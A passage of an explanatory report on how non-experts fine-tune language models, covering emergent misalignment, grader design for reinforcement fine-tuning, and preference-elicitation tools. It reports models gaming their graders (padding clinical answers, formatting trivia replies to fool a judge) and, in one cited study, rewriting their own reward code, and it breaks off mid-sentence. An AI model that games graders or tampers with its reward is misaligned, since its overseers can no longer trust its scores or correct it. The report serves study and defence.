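Most of these experiments used thousands of answers that someone had deliberately made bad. A shop's old emails are a mix of good replies, hurried ones and honest mistakes. If a model infers what kind of person wrote its examples, an error that honest people often make is weak evidence of malice, so we would expect training on it to affect the model's other behavior less.

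Wang and colleagues tested this with material that people had written for other purposes, including vulnerable functions from public code and naturally wrong solutions to maths problems. After training on it, GPT-4o gave some misaligned answers but also became incoherent. Among models that still wrote coherently, under 1% of answers were misaligned. Training on the flawed datasets gave only slightly and inconsistently worse results than training on the sound ones, and it did not activate the feature linked to malicious characters. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers before training, both incoherence and misalignment fell, so the unfamiliar style of the writing may have been more of a problem than the errors in it.

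In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. Both sets of answers caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. The difference suggests that quality matters, but since good answers also caused misalignment, part of the effect must come from something other than bad advice.

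Even training on harmless but unusual examples can lead a model to give some misaligned answers. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% after training on crude toilet humour. When a model trained on flawed data gives a few per cent of misaligned answers, the cause may therefore be that the examples were unusual rather than that they were wrong.

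The most likely flaws in a shop's emails are probably flattery and overconfident promises. Domingues and colleagues found that a dataset that taught models to flatter and one that taught them to make up facts each shifted behaviour in other areas more than twice as far as incorrect financial advice did. Researchers built those datasets to be bad throughout, so the results are weak evidence about a file with an occasional "Great choice!" or a wrong delivery date.

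On this evidence, a model trained on a typical customer's few dozen or few hundred mostly sound examples seems unlikely to become broadly misaligned, and much more likely to offer an unwanted discount. The risk of broad misalignment is higher for someone who trains on a large archive from a single bad source, such as a sales team that routinely misled people. No study here followed a lay customer who trained a model on her own records, so this judgement rests only on tests of models.

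She also cannot settle the matter by asking a chatbot to read the file. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues built test datasets that included real chat data in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples were flawed. They asked leading models to predict which kinds of bad behaviour would increase after training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A purpose-built system that combined a closer reading of the data with results from earlier training runs reached 0.80. The owner is better off questioning the trained model, starting with the products and complaints covered in her weakest replies.

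## Writing a grader for reinforcement fine-tuning

A file of examples contains only replies the shop owner has already written. For reinforcement fine-tuning, she instead supplies a rule that gives any reply a numerical score, and the model writes the replies. She doesn't have to write fifty good answers, but training can reward a reply she never imagined.

### How the loop works

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* summarizes each round of training as "sample, grade, update". The model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, the grader scores them, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. These steps repeat until the data runs out or the customer stops the job.

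Suppose the prompt is the email from the customer with the used casserole dish, whose request the owner's policy is to refuse kindly. The model writes four replies, and her grader gives each up to one point for length and five for estimated satisfaction:

| Reply | Length point | Satisfaction | Total | Against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind refusal, 80 words | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| Kind refusal, 150 words | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | −1.5 |
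| Refund, 70 words | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | +1.0 |
| Refund and 20% off the next order, 90 words | 1 | 5.0 | 6.0 | +1.5 |

A common version of the method compares each score with the average for the same prompt, which is 4.5 here. This round therefore makes both refunds more likely and both refusals less likely, including the short refusal the owner would have sent herself.

In the notation used earlier, S(x, y) is now the grader's score for answer y to prompt x, and U(x, y) the owner's own judgement of it on the same scale. Training looks for weights θ that maximise the expected score, averaged over the prompts in the file and the answers that a model with those weights writes:

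J(θ) = E[S(x, y)] = E[U(x, y)] + E[S(x, y) − U(x, y)].

The first term on the right is what she wants, and the second is how far the grader overrates the answers. Training raises their sum, and the calculation doesn't separate them. Random scoring errors mostly cancel out over thousands of answers, but a consistent error, such as a judge's preference for refunds, pushes training in the same direction every time.

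Even a small advantage compounds over rounds of training. Suppose one reply in 1,000 wrongly offers a refund, and each round multiplies the odds of such a reply by 1.1. The share is about 1% after 25 rounds, 51% after 73 and 93% after 100. An owner who checked a few replies early on would probably not see any of these refunds.

A grader can only reward behaviour that the model produces. With 100 prompts and eight answers to each, a kind of reply that the model writes one time in 1,000 has a 55% chance of appearing in the first pass through the file and a 98% chance of appearing within five passes. Rarer behaviours may never appear. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained models against biased judges, and in two settings the models never exploited the bias. The researchers suspect that the behaviours the bias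 favoured were too rare in those subjects for the models to find them in the time allowed.

### The kinds of grader

OpenAI, which is closing its fine-tuning service, offered four basic types of grader and a way to combine them. OpenAI's *Graders* describes how each works. The shop examples below are invented.

| Grader | How it scores | Use in the shop | An easy way to score well |
|---|---|---|---|
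| String check | 1 or 0, depending on whether the answer matches or contains a given text | Does the reply mention a refund? | "We can't offer a refund" |
| Text similarity | Closeness of wording to a reference answer | Comparison with the owner's own reply | Her usual phrases around the wrong decision |
| Model judge | A second model follows written scoring instructions | Estimated satisfaction | Generous refunds |
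| Program | A short piece of Python code returns a number | One point for under 120 words | A one-line reply |
| Weighted mixture | A formula combines several scores | Length plus satisfaction | Giving up the length point to gain more on satisfaction |

The formula that combines the scores in a mixture may get too little thought. OpenAI's example averages a similarity score for a person's name with a strict check of their email address, so an answer with a perfect name and a wrong address still gets 0.5. Multiplying the two scores would give it zero. OpenAI's formulas allowed multiplication and taking the lower of two scores, so someone writing a grader could make one requirement a condition for getting any credit. The owner's grader adds its scores, so a 400-word reply can make up for its length by pleasing the customer.

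OpenAI recommends a score that rises gradually as answers improve, because a strict pass-or-fail grader gives the model little to learn from. For example, if the model gives eight answers to a prompt and all of them score zero, none is better than the average. OpenAI also tells customers to guard against shortcuts. The two recommendations conflict to some extent, because a wrong answer that resembles a partly right one can earn the same partial credit.

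A task for reinforcement fine-tuning should be unambiguous. OpenAI's test is whether qualified experts, working independently with only the information the model has, reach the same answer. Sorting emails into "refund request" and "other" would probably pass, but scoring the warmth of a refusal probably wouldn't. People often change their criteria as they grade, so the owner might score the same refusal differently a second time. The task should also be hard to guess. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average on balanced yes-or-no questions, and always choosing the more common answer scores higher on unbalanced ones, as with the shop's cancellations. The model must also succeed some of the time already, or there is no good answer to reinforce.

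### OpenAI's clinical grader

OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) works through a complete case for developers and machine-learning practitioners. The task was to read a short description of a patient and name the most likely outcome or phenomenon in exactly one phrase. OpenAI took 100 cases for training and 100 for testing, and started with a grader that any programmer could write in a few minutes:

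score = 0.85 × word overlap + 0.15 × exact match.

Here are some of the scores it gave to o4-mini's answers before any training:

| Model's answer | Reference answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| enveloped double stranded linear dna virus | double-stranded, enveloped dna virus | 0.85 |
| gallstone ileus | gall stone ileus | 0.82 |
| hypopituitarism | pituitary adenoma | 0.48 |
| amygdala | hippocampus | 0.18 |

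Hypopituitarism is a shortage of pituitary hormones, and an adenoma is a tumour that can cause it. A doctor might give some credit for that connection, but the formula's score is based on spelling. The two answers have no whole word in common, so the overlap measure compares letters. Nine characters of one appear in the same order in the other, and the two have 32 characters in total, so the similarity is 2 × 9/32 = 0.5625. Multiplying by 0.85 gives about 0.48.

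A bigger flaw is that the measure gives full marks when one text contains all the words of the other, whatever else the longer one includes. OpenAI took the measure from RapidFuzz, a text-matching library whose documentation confirms this behavior. A model could therefore list several diagnoses and score 0.85 whenever the right one was among them. Suppose a single guess is right, word for word, 40% of the time, and a list contains the right answer 80% of the time. If misses score zero, the guess averages 0.40 and the list averages 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68. The list would still score higher if it contained the answer only 48% of the time. The single word "fever" would also score 0.85 when the reference answer is "acute rheumatic fever", because the reference answer contains it.

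The score barely moved in OpenAI's first training run, which had neither of these problems. OpenAI concluded that grading by matching text gave the model too little to learn from.

It then replaced the formula with a model judge, GPT-4.1, which added up points: 0.15 for an exact match, 0.35 for a clinical synonym, 0.35 for the same family of disease, 0.15 for a shared term, and a deduction of 0.10 for an unrelated answer. Scores rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, because the model being trained had started to exploit the new grader by padding its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. Where the right answer was to continue one drug, it might add a second drug, a minimum number of days and a target blood-test result.

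The prompt still included an instruction to answer in exactly one phrase, but the judge's list included no penalty for ignoring it. A person reading the prompt would assume the rule still applied, when in reinforcement fine-tuning a rule affects training only if the grader scores compliance with it.

OpenAI had tested the judge beforehand, using another of its models, o3, to check that better answers got higher scores. But the answers in that test came from the model before training, when it didn't pad them. A grader can rank those answers correctly and still fail on the ones the model produces during training, so a customer needs to test the grader again as the model changes.

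To fix the grader, OpenAI showed o3 some of the padded answers and rewrote the judge's instructions, adding worked examples of good and bad answers. Under the new instructions, the judge rates each answer on a six-level scale of clinical closeness, which counts for 90% of the score. The other 10% comes from a measure of wording that falls when an answer contains extra text. After training with this grader, the model averaged about 0.72 on the test cases, up from 0.67 before.

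The five-point gain is modest evidence that the model's medical answers improved. The repaired grader produced both figures, and the score from the original formula hardly improved. Three runs of o3 on the same 100 cases, with no training in between, ranged from 0.65 to 0.71, so chance alone can move a score by several points. Some padding also remained. In one of the worked examples, "riboflavin deficiency" gets 0.825 when the right answer is "riboflavin", although the first is a lack of the vitamin and the second is the vitamin itself. OpenAI did not have doctors check the grader for this demonstration and tells customers that expert review is essential. A non-expert in machine learning could have the advantage here, since a doctor who doesn't know how the training works might quickly spot the problem with the riboflavin example.

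### When a model is the judge

OpenAI found the padding by reading the answers. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case that was noticed only because one line on a chart looked odd. Su was training four small models on four mixtures of tasks, 16 runs in all, for research on something else. In some runs, GPT-4o marked the model's answers to trivia questions correct or incorrect by comparing them with the right answers. One model, trained on trivia alone, showed no improvement for about 400 steps and then suddenly appeared to become excellent.

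On a fixed set of 150 questions at the end of training, the judge marked 31.3% of this model's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the right answer. The model had learned to write longer replies with headings, bullet points, bold text and invented "Key context" sections. To check whether the formatting was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add similar structure to the untrained model's answers without changing their content. The judge then marked 17.3% of them correct, up from 5.3%.

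Two of the usual precautions failed. Running the judge five times on the same answers gave nearly the same result each time, because the error was consistent. Testing on 150 new questions from a collection that Su had kept out of training did not help either, because the same kind of judge marked them. Holding back data protects an AutoML user against a model that has memorised its rows, but not against a faulty scoring rule. Choosing which version of a model to keep can have the same weakness. OpenAI saved the three versions with the highest validation scores, but those scores came from the customer's own grader, so a version that had learned to exploit the grader could easily be among them.

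A crude text search for the right answer in each reply did work, and anyone with a list of answers could run one. Su then replaced the judge's long, example-filled instructions with five lines asking whether the two answers meant the same thing, and saw no more reward hacking in many later runs. The shorter instructions may be the reason, but Su also changed other settings, and only one run in 16 had gone wrong before the changes. At that rate, there was about a 36% chance that none of 16 more runs with the old judge would have gone wrong.

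Detailed scoring instructions don't reliably prevent the problem. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers trained models on medical and science questions using rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each question, and also had a stronger judge score the answers. With enough training, the models learned to satisfy the original judge without writing better answers. Removing a random part of each rubric at every training step made this harder, and removing 30 to 50% of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs weak criteria before training starts. It also describes earlier research in which training against an imperfect scoring model beyond a certain point made answers worse by a better measure, so stopping early may help.

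A second judge is most useful if its weaknesses differ from the first's. In the experiments with biased judges, models that had learned to hack did worse on tests of the subject they had trained on, but some dropped very little on a general test marked by another language model. The researchers suspect that the second judge rewarded the same tricks. The shop owner could avoid this by reading twenty replies herself with the scores hidden. OpenAI similarly recommends checking for a hacked grader by looking for a model that scores well with the grader but badly with human experts.

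### Who writes sound reward functions

Developers and researchers wrote nearly all the graders described so far, and there is little evidence about how non-experts write them. The closest research is on reward functions, the scoring rules that reinforcement learning uses to train software agents in games, simulations and robots.

People trained in reinforcement learning often get reward functions wrong. Booth, Knox and colleagues recruited 30 people for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth, and most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants set the reward for each of the four combinations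 of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted rewards that did not encode the task, because in at least some layouts the best way to collect points was not the best way to stay fed. One participant thought being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it 1, gave being both −1, and ranked the other two states in between, with 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. An agent with these rewards does best by staying at the water and drinking forever, collecting 0.3 at a time while it starves, even though each value looks sensible on its own.

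Most participants made some version of this mistake. They judged how good each situation was on its own, but training adds up points over time. Giving 1 point whenever the agent was fed and 0 otherwise would also have avoided the problem, and all the available learning methods could handle that reward, but 97% of participants added something more elaborate. Twenty-two participants tried more than one version and had rewards that worked in at least the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had rejected a version that did much better with at least one standard learning method than the one they submitted.

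A grader for text usually gives one score to a finished answer, so there is no exact equivalent of an agent drinking forever. But a checklist that awards points for an apology, an explanation and an offer can create a similar problem. Each item seems right by itself, and the model learns to include all three.

Trial and error is also normal outside the laboratory. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had designed rewards for self-driving cars, and all eight teams that described their process had adjusted the rewards until the car drove acceptably. This is a reasonable way to find faults that show up in testing, but it can miss those that appear only in new situations, like the layouts with food and water far apart.

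In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), lay people recruited online trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. After each step, they chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Of 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that a dog trying to maximise its rewards could exploit by going round in circles and never entering the house. One such loop, up the path and back through the garden, earned the dog an average net reward of 1.20.

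Ho and colleagues concluded that people use rewards mainly to communicate. They give a treat to say "yes, that way", and a dog that understood the message would go to the house. The participants' feedback was reasonable for that kind of learner, but reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model to maximise reward. If the shop owner gives a point for an apology, she probably means that an apology is a good sign when something has gone wrong, but training would also favour an apology to a customer who only asked whether a lid fits.

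Judging dogs on a path is very different from working with customer emails, and participants in that experiment judged single steps without writing a general rule. Research on serving someone else's goals has also tended to have specialists choose the rewards. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), for example, 11 practitioners chose between reward functions on behalf of another person, such as an expert in the subject. No lay person wrote a grader for a language model in any of these studies.

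The owner would probably ask a chatbot to write the grader. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested systems in which a language model writes a reward function for a simulated robot and revises it based on the robot's behavior. Some robots scored well on the benchmark's own measure of success while doing something no one would want. One robot meant to scratch a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. On walking and crawling tasks, nine trained robots reached at least 75% of the benchmark score, and the raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, and both had co-written the paper, but flailing across the floor is easy to recognize as unnatural.

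In the same study, human ratings of whether a robot had completed its task agreed fairly well with the benchmark on simple jobs such as pressing a button, but only weakly on caring for a patient, where success depends on forces that a video doesn't show. Similarly, a reply that promises delivery on Tuesday reads well, but the shop owner can't mark it without checking the order.

### Whether reward hacking spreads

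A model that offers too many refunds is an expensive nuisance. Researchers also worry that learning to exploit one grader might lead a model to exploit others, or to behave badly in ways unrelated to scores, much as models trained on insecure code did.

According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), researchers trained models on examples of harmless cheating, and the models then found new exploits in new settings and, in some cases, misbehaved more broadly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a version with extra reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. That comparison covers one family of models on one test, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining such rates from different studies.

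The most alarming result comes from the most artificial experiment. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This tampering occurred in under 1% of cases, but further training against it did not remove it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews this experiment and a 2025 study of reasoning models that gamed their tasks, and rates the evidence as consistent but weak. No ordinary customer would put a model through such a series of tasks, so the result is better evidence that gaming tasks can lead to reward tampering than that it is likely to.

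How often a model exploits loopholes without being asked seems to depend heavily on the model. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole. During reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models learned to exploit these very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for loopholes. The researchers then trained models on worked examples of 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for loopholes, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

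Inoculation prompting is one way to limit the spread. The training prompts openly ask for the bad behaviour, and the prompts used afterwards don't. This resembles the educational control in the insecure-code experiment. In a 2025 post, Anthropic cites studies in which the technique prevented emergent misalignment and reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Anthropic also found that the best wording was hard to predict and that the benefit sometimes faded with more passes through the data. Prompts that resemble the training ones might also bring the behaviour back, as they did with the educational control.

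A shop owner could add such a line to the prompts in her training file. But to word it well, she would need some idea of the shortcut the model would find, and if she knew that, she could change the grader instead.

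## Tools that help people state and test their goals

The shop owner can close off a shortcut in a grader only if she thinks of it first. The other ways of stating a goal have the same limit, since she can write down only the cases and preferences that occur to her. Some tools try to help her think of more by guiding her through the steps, asking her questions, drafting rules for her to correct, or showing her what the system does.

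### Guidance through the steps

A guidance tool sets out the usual steps of a job and the choices at each one. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments*, published in November 2026 by researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Medicine in Germany, tested such a tool for beginners in machine learning. The 18 participants, mostly students with technical backgrounds, planned a model to predict strokes from patient records. They averaged 3.8 years of programming experience and 1.5 years of machine learning experience, far more than a typical shop owner has.

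The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as a column showing whether a patient was alive three months after a stroke. It was blank for everyone who hadn't had a stroke, so it gave away the answer, like the exit-survey column in the shop's table. Participants first worked on the plan for about half an hour with any help they liked, including ChatGPT. They then had about another half hour to learn a tool called mlguide and correct their answers. Mlguide ranks suitable methods for the problem a user describes, using evidence from the research literature.

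Participants made overall plans by putting ready-made steps in order, earning points for correct steps and losing points for mistakes. The average score rose from 5.67 to 7.78, and more experienced participants gained more. A separate quiz covered specific choices, such as how to split the data and which metric to use when missing a stroke is worse than a false alarm. Quiz scores did not improve significantly, and neither did confidence, which went from 4.72 to 4.94 on a seven-point scale.

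Everyone used mlguide second, so some of the improvement may have come from spending longer on the same problem. The sample is also too small to show that guidance has no effect on specific choices. With 18 people, a simple before-and-after comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. Still, the results suggest that a tool could get the shop owner to hold back rows for testing without helping her see that accuracy is a poor metric for rare cancellations. The study did not test the decision about what to predict, because the researchers had already made it.

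The same participants then tried simple tasks in a visual no-code tool and in Google Colab, where users write code. They found the visual tool more stimulating, but reported a similar workload with both and were about equally willing to use either.

### Questions that draw out preferences

A model can ask the owner about the shop's returns policy, which general guidance can't supply. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested this approach with 388 people, most recruited online. Participants had five minutes to convey their preferences to GPT-4 on one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a paragraph, while others answered the model's questions or judged examples it had made up. GPT-4 then predicted their decisions on new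 cases.

The model's questions and examples led to better predictions than written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three subjects, though the study was too small to confirm the difference on one of them, stealing bread. Participants generally found interacting with the model no more demanding than writing, and often less so. This is fairly direct evidence of a useful but uneven benefit for lay people.

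For email addresses, the model's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu, which the rule had left out.

A model can't ask about everything, so it needs some way to choose. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the expected result of acting after the answer, minus the expected result of acting now:

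V(a) = E_o[max_y E[U(y) | a, o]] − max_y E[U(y)].

Here a is the question, o the answer, y what the assistant produces and U(y) how good the user would judge it to be, all given the conversation so far. Suppose the shop's assistant estimates a 60% chance that the owner would refuse a refund for a used casserole dish, and a wrong guess either way costs £30. Its best guess is to refuse, which has a 40% chance of being wrong and so an expected cost of £12. Her answer would remove that cost, so the question is worth £12, and the assistant should ask if interrupting her costs £2. If it were 95% sure, the question would be worth only £1.50 and it should go ahead without asking. The calculation depends on the assistant's estimate of its own uncertainty, so an assistant that is confident but wrong about her policy won't ask.

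Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model to ask better questions by removing details from picture descriptions and rewarding the model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. When the simulated user answered every question, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the missing details, compared with 27.7% for the untrained model asking the same number of questions.

The researchers then asked 76 people to recreate pictures by describing them and answering questions for as long as they liked. The trained model's results matched the pictures better, and participants answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9 and finished each round in 440 seconds instead of 534. But the questions and answers were longer, so the average exchange grew from 195 words to 267. Participants could see the picture throughout, so they only had to describe a settled goal, unlike a shop owner who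 hasn't decided what to do about used dishes.

### The cost of being asked

People who are new to agents may need these questions most. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that some first-time users typed only the first step of a task, expecting to add the rest later, but the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others wrote very detailed prompts to keep the agent from going astray.

Discouraging questions can also reduce how much work an agent completes. In *LHAW* (2026), researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that its user was nearby and waiting to answer questions, or that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The agent passed 64.9% of the tasks' checkpoints with the waiting user and 56% with the busy one, although each question it asked the busy user helped about 1.4 times as much.

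An agent should also recognise when it doesn't need to ask. On one set of test requests, the agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6% of the vague ones. Across vague and complete requests, its decision whether to ask was correct 84% of the time. The 84% figure is a better guide to how annoying the agent would be, because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the vague requests.

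*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats a person's attention as a resource that several tasks share, and lets an agent do other work while it waits for a reply. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents a budget for interruptions, but its conversations used simulated users, and paid annotators judged how burdensome the conversations were. This is weak evidence of how real users would feel about repeated questions.

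### Drafted graders and changing criteria

A model can also draft rules for the owner to correct. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps people write graders. EvalGen uses GPT-4 to suggest criteria from the user's prompt and write several possible checks for each one, either as code or as instructions for a model judge. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

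In a test on 100 product descriptions, the researchers chose the criteria themselves, and EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, compared with 49% for a fully automatic system's nine checks. Both wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones, so even the better set would need a lot of correction.

Nine people who built language-model software at work tried EvalGen on a prompt for extracting well-known names from tweets. Eight were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. But when asked whether the finished checks agreed with their own marks, participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 out of 7. Those who gave low ratings did so mainly because they were still unsure of their criteria.

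Shankar and colleagues call this problem criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out what their criteria are. As one participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to pass outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. One of these two said twice that they had graded an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

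People can't fully write a goal in advance if some of their criteria depend on outputs they haven't seen. The shop owner may have no view on whether her assistant can recommend a rival shop's lighter dish in a polite refusal until it does so. Reinforcement fine-tuning makes this harder because training can produce kinds of answers that didn't exist when she wrote the grader, as happened with the padded answers in OpenAI's clinical example.

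A study of nine developers working for up to 40 minutes can't show that criteria never settle. The researchers doubt that more time would have helped participants settle theirs, because they were adapting their criteria to the model's behaviour. A shop that gets the same few kinds of email every day would probably settle most of its criteria within weeks, then have to reconsider some when its products or the model changed.

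*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) examines whether tuning a system to people's standards still helps after those standards change. The researchers tuned a system that generates research ideas to a first wave of human ratings. In the second wave, they used control ideas to separate changes in people's standards from changes in the quality of the ideas. The shop owner could similarly mix a few old replies into each new batch she marks. If she marks the old replies differently than before, her standards have changed.

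Even a well-chosen criterion may have little effect on a model judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for judging answers about health and left the answers unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but flipped in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. An owner can run the same test by reversing one of her own rules and checking whether the scores change.

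### Test cases and side-by-side comparison

If people work out what they want by looking at outputs, it helps to show them outputs that raise difficult questions. Participants in the 2023 recipe-bot study mostly ignored the testing tools they had, so it may also help to generate test cases for them. *Botender* generates situations meant to make a community reconsider its bot's instructions. In its validation study, 90 people judged which of two sets of cases revealed more problems with a prompt. This is a reasonable measure of whether people notice faults, but it doesn't show whether they can fix them.

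It is easier to generate a customer's message automatically than to determine the right reply. According to *Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots* (2025), earlier test generators often produced incorrect tests because they had to predict what the chatbot should say. The paper's tool instead runs each conversation and records the chatbot's actual replies, so it can repeat the test later. This would help the owner notice when a new model changes her assistant's behaviour. But if the assistant already gives refunds for used casserole dishes, the tool will record that as the expected reply, so she still has to approve the recordings.

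Many people find it easier to choose between two replies than to write a rule that separates them. *LLM Comparator* (2024), a tool for researchers who develop models, displays two models' answers side by side and highlights the words they share. It also shows a third model's ratings and summarises the reasons for them. If four of six ratings favour one answer, the summary covers only those four, so it could leave out a serious fault mentioned in the other two.

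*Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024) tested displays for larger sets of responses with end users, who compared 10 responses to write an email and 50 to choose between two models. The shop owner would benefit most from comparing replies to the same thirty emails before and after a change to the instructions. With that comparison, she would have seen the new casserole refund as soon as she added her sentence about unhappy customers.

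### Treating the stated goal as evidence

With all these tools, the system still follows whatever goal the owner writes. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a system should instead treat the stated goal as evidence of what its author wants. In their example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. Her test maps contain only grass, dirt and targets, and she never thinks about lava. A robot that follows her reward literally may drive through lava on a new map.

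Inverse reward design also considers other goals the designer might have had. A goal that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on her test maps, so the fact that she didn't mention lava is no evidence that she doesn't mind it. If w* is the true goal, w̃ the stated one and M̃ the situations she had in mind, the method assumes that

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × the expected value, under w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃).

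A larger β means the designer is better at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each possible goal is the true one, and the robot chooses a route that is acceptable even under the plausible goal where it does worst.

When the shop owner wrote her sentence about unhappy customers, she had only the broken kettle in mind, and "refund faulty items" would have handled the kettle equally well. The two rules lead to different outcomes for the casserole dish, so a cautious assistant would ask her about it. To do this, it would need a record of the cases she had tested.

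The experiments used small simulated grids, and the researchers chose the stated rewards themselves, so no human designers took part. The method also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) reduces the designer's work by letting her state a separate goal for each situation. The robot then combines these goals to estimate what she really wants.

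None of the products described so far appears to use inverse reward design. A chatbot that infers that "30 days" means 30 days from delivery does something loosely similar, but OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning treats the customer's grader as the true objective and maximises its score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes this as the usual situation, in which the true goal is too complex to write down exactly and the agent optimises a proxy.

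### Confidence and quality

Helping people state a goal can also make them check the result less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to use an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before getting a recommendation. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a stated requirement. For instance, someone who needed a lock within a week and wanted to install it themselves might get one they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive.

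| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 61 | 68 |
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who answered questions also felt better understood and more satisfied. They were more willing to accept any recommendation, good or bad, but could tell the two apart about as well as people who weren't asked anything. The gap between acceptance rates for good and bad recommendations was 24 points, compared with 22 in the group that wasn't asked.

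Whether that does harm depends on how much the questions improve the recommendations. If they reduced the share of flawed recommendations by a quarter, people would accept as many flawed ones as before, because three-quarters of 52% is 39%. A bigger reduction would leave people better off. The experiment couldn't measure this benefit because the researchers fixed the number of flaws. The elicitation studies suggest that questions improve results, but those studies measured predictions and pictures rather than broken requirements.

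The assistant's questions also affected which mistakes people overlooked. Participants accepted 60% of flawed recommendations when the flaw concerned something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned something else. They had nothing at stake, so a shop owner who pays for each mistaken refund might check more carefully.

Tools that make people examine outputs may be less likely to cause overconfidence. EvalGen left several users doubting their criteria, which is uncomfortable but useful before training starts. An owner who has just answered her assistant's questions about refunds should check its refund replies first, even though they may seem least in need of checking.

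## Whether fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals

The tools in the previous section help the shop owner notice wishes she hadn't stated. They are unlikely to prompt her to add "keep refusing harmful requests", because the model already does that when she gets it. For example, its developer trained it to refuse to help a customer read his ex-wife's emails. Her file of friendly replies about pans and deliveries has nothing to do with such requests, so she would assume that training on it won't affect the refusals.

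Fine-tuning a model on harmless data often has little effect on its refusals. In several studies of newer models, it changed the share of harmful requests that a model answered by only a few percentage points, and sometimes the share fell. Other researchers have measured much larger increases, and they disagree about how typical these are. All the evidence comes from researchers' tests of models that they or other developers had trained, not from lay customers. It also concerns only how models respond to harmful requests, not emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly unprompted.

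### Counting harmful answers

To measure the effect, researchers send a model a fixed set of harmful requests, train it, and send the same set again. They then compare the harmful-compliance rate, the share of requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even when the "attack" is a plain question. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines it as

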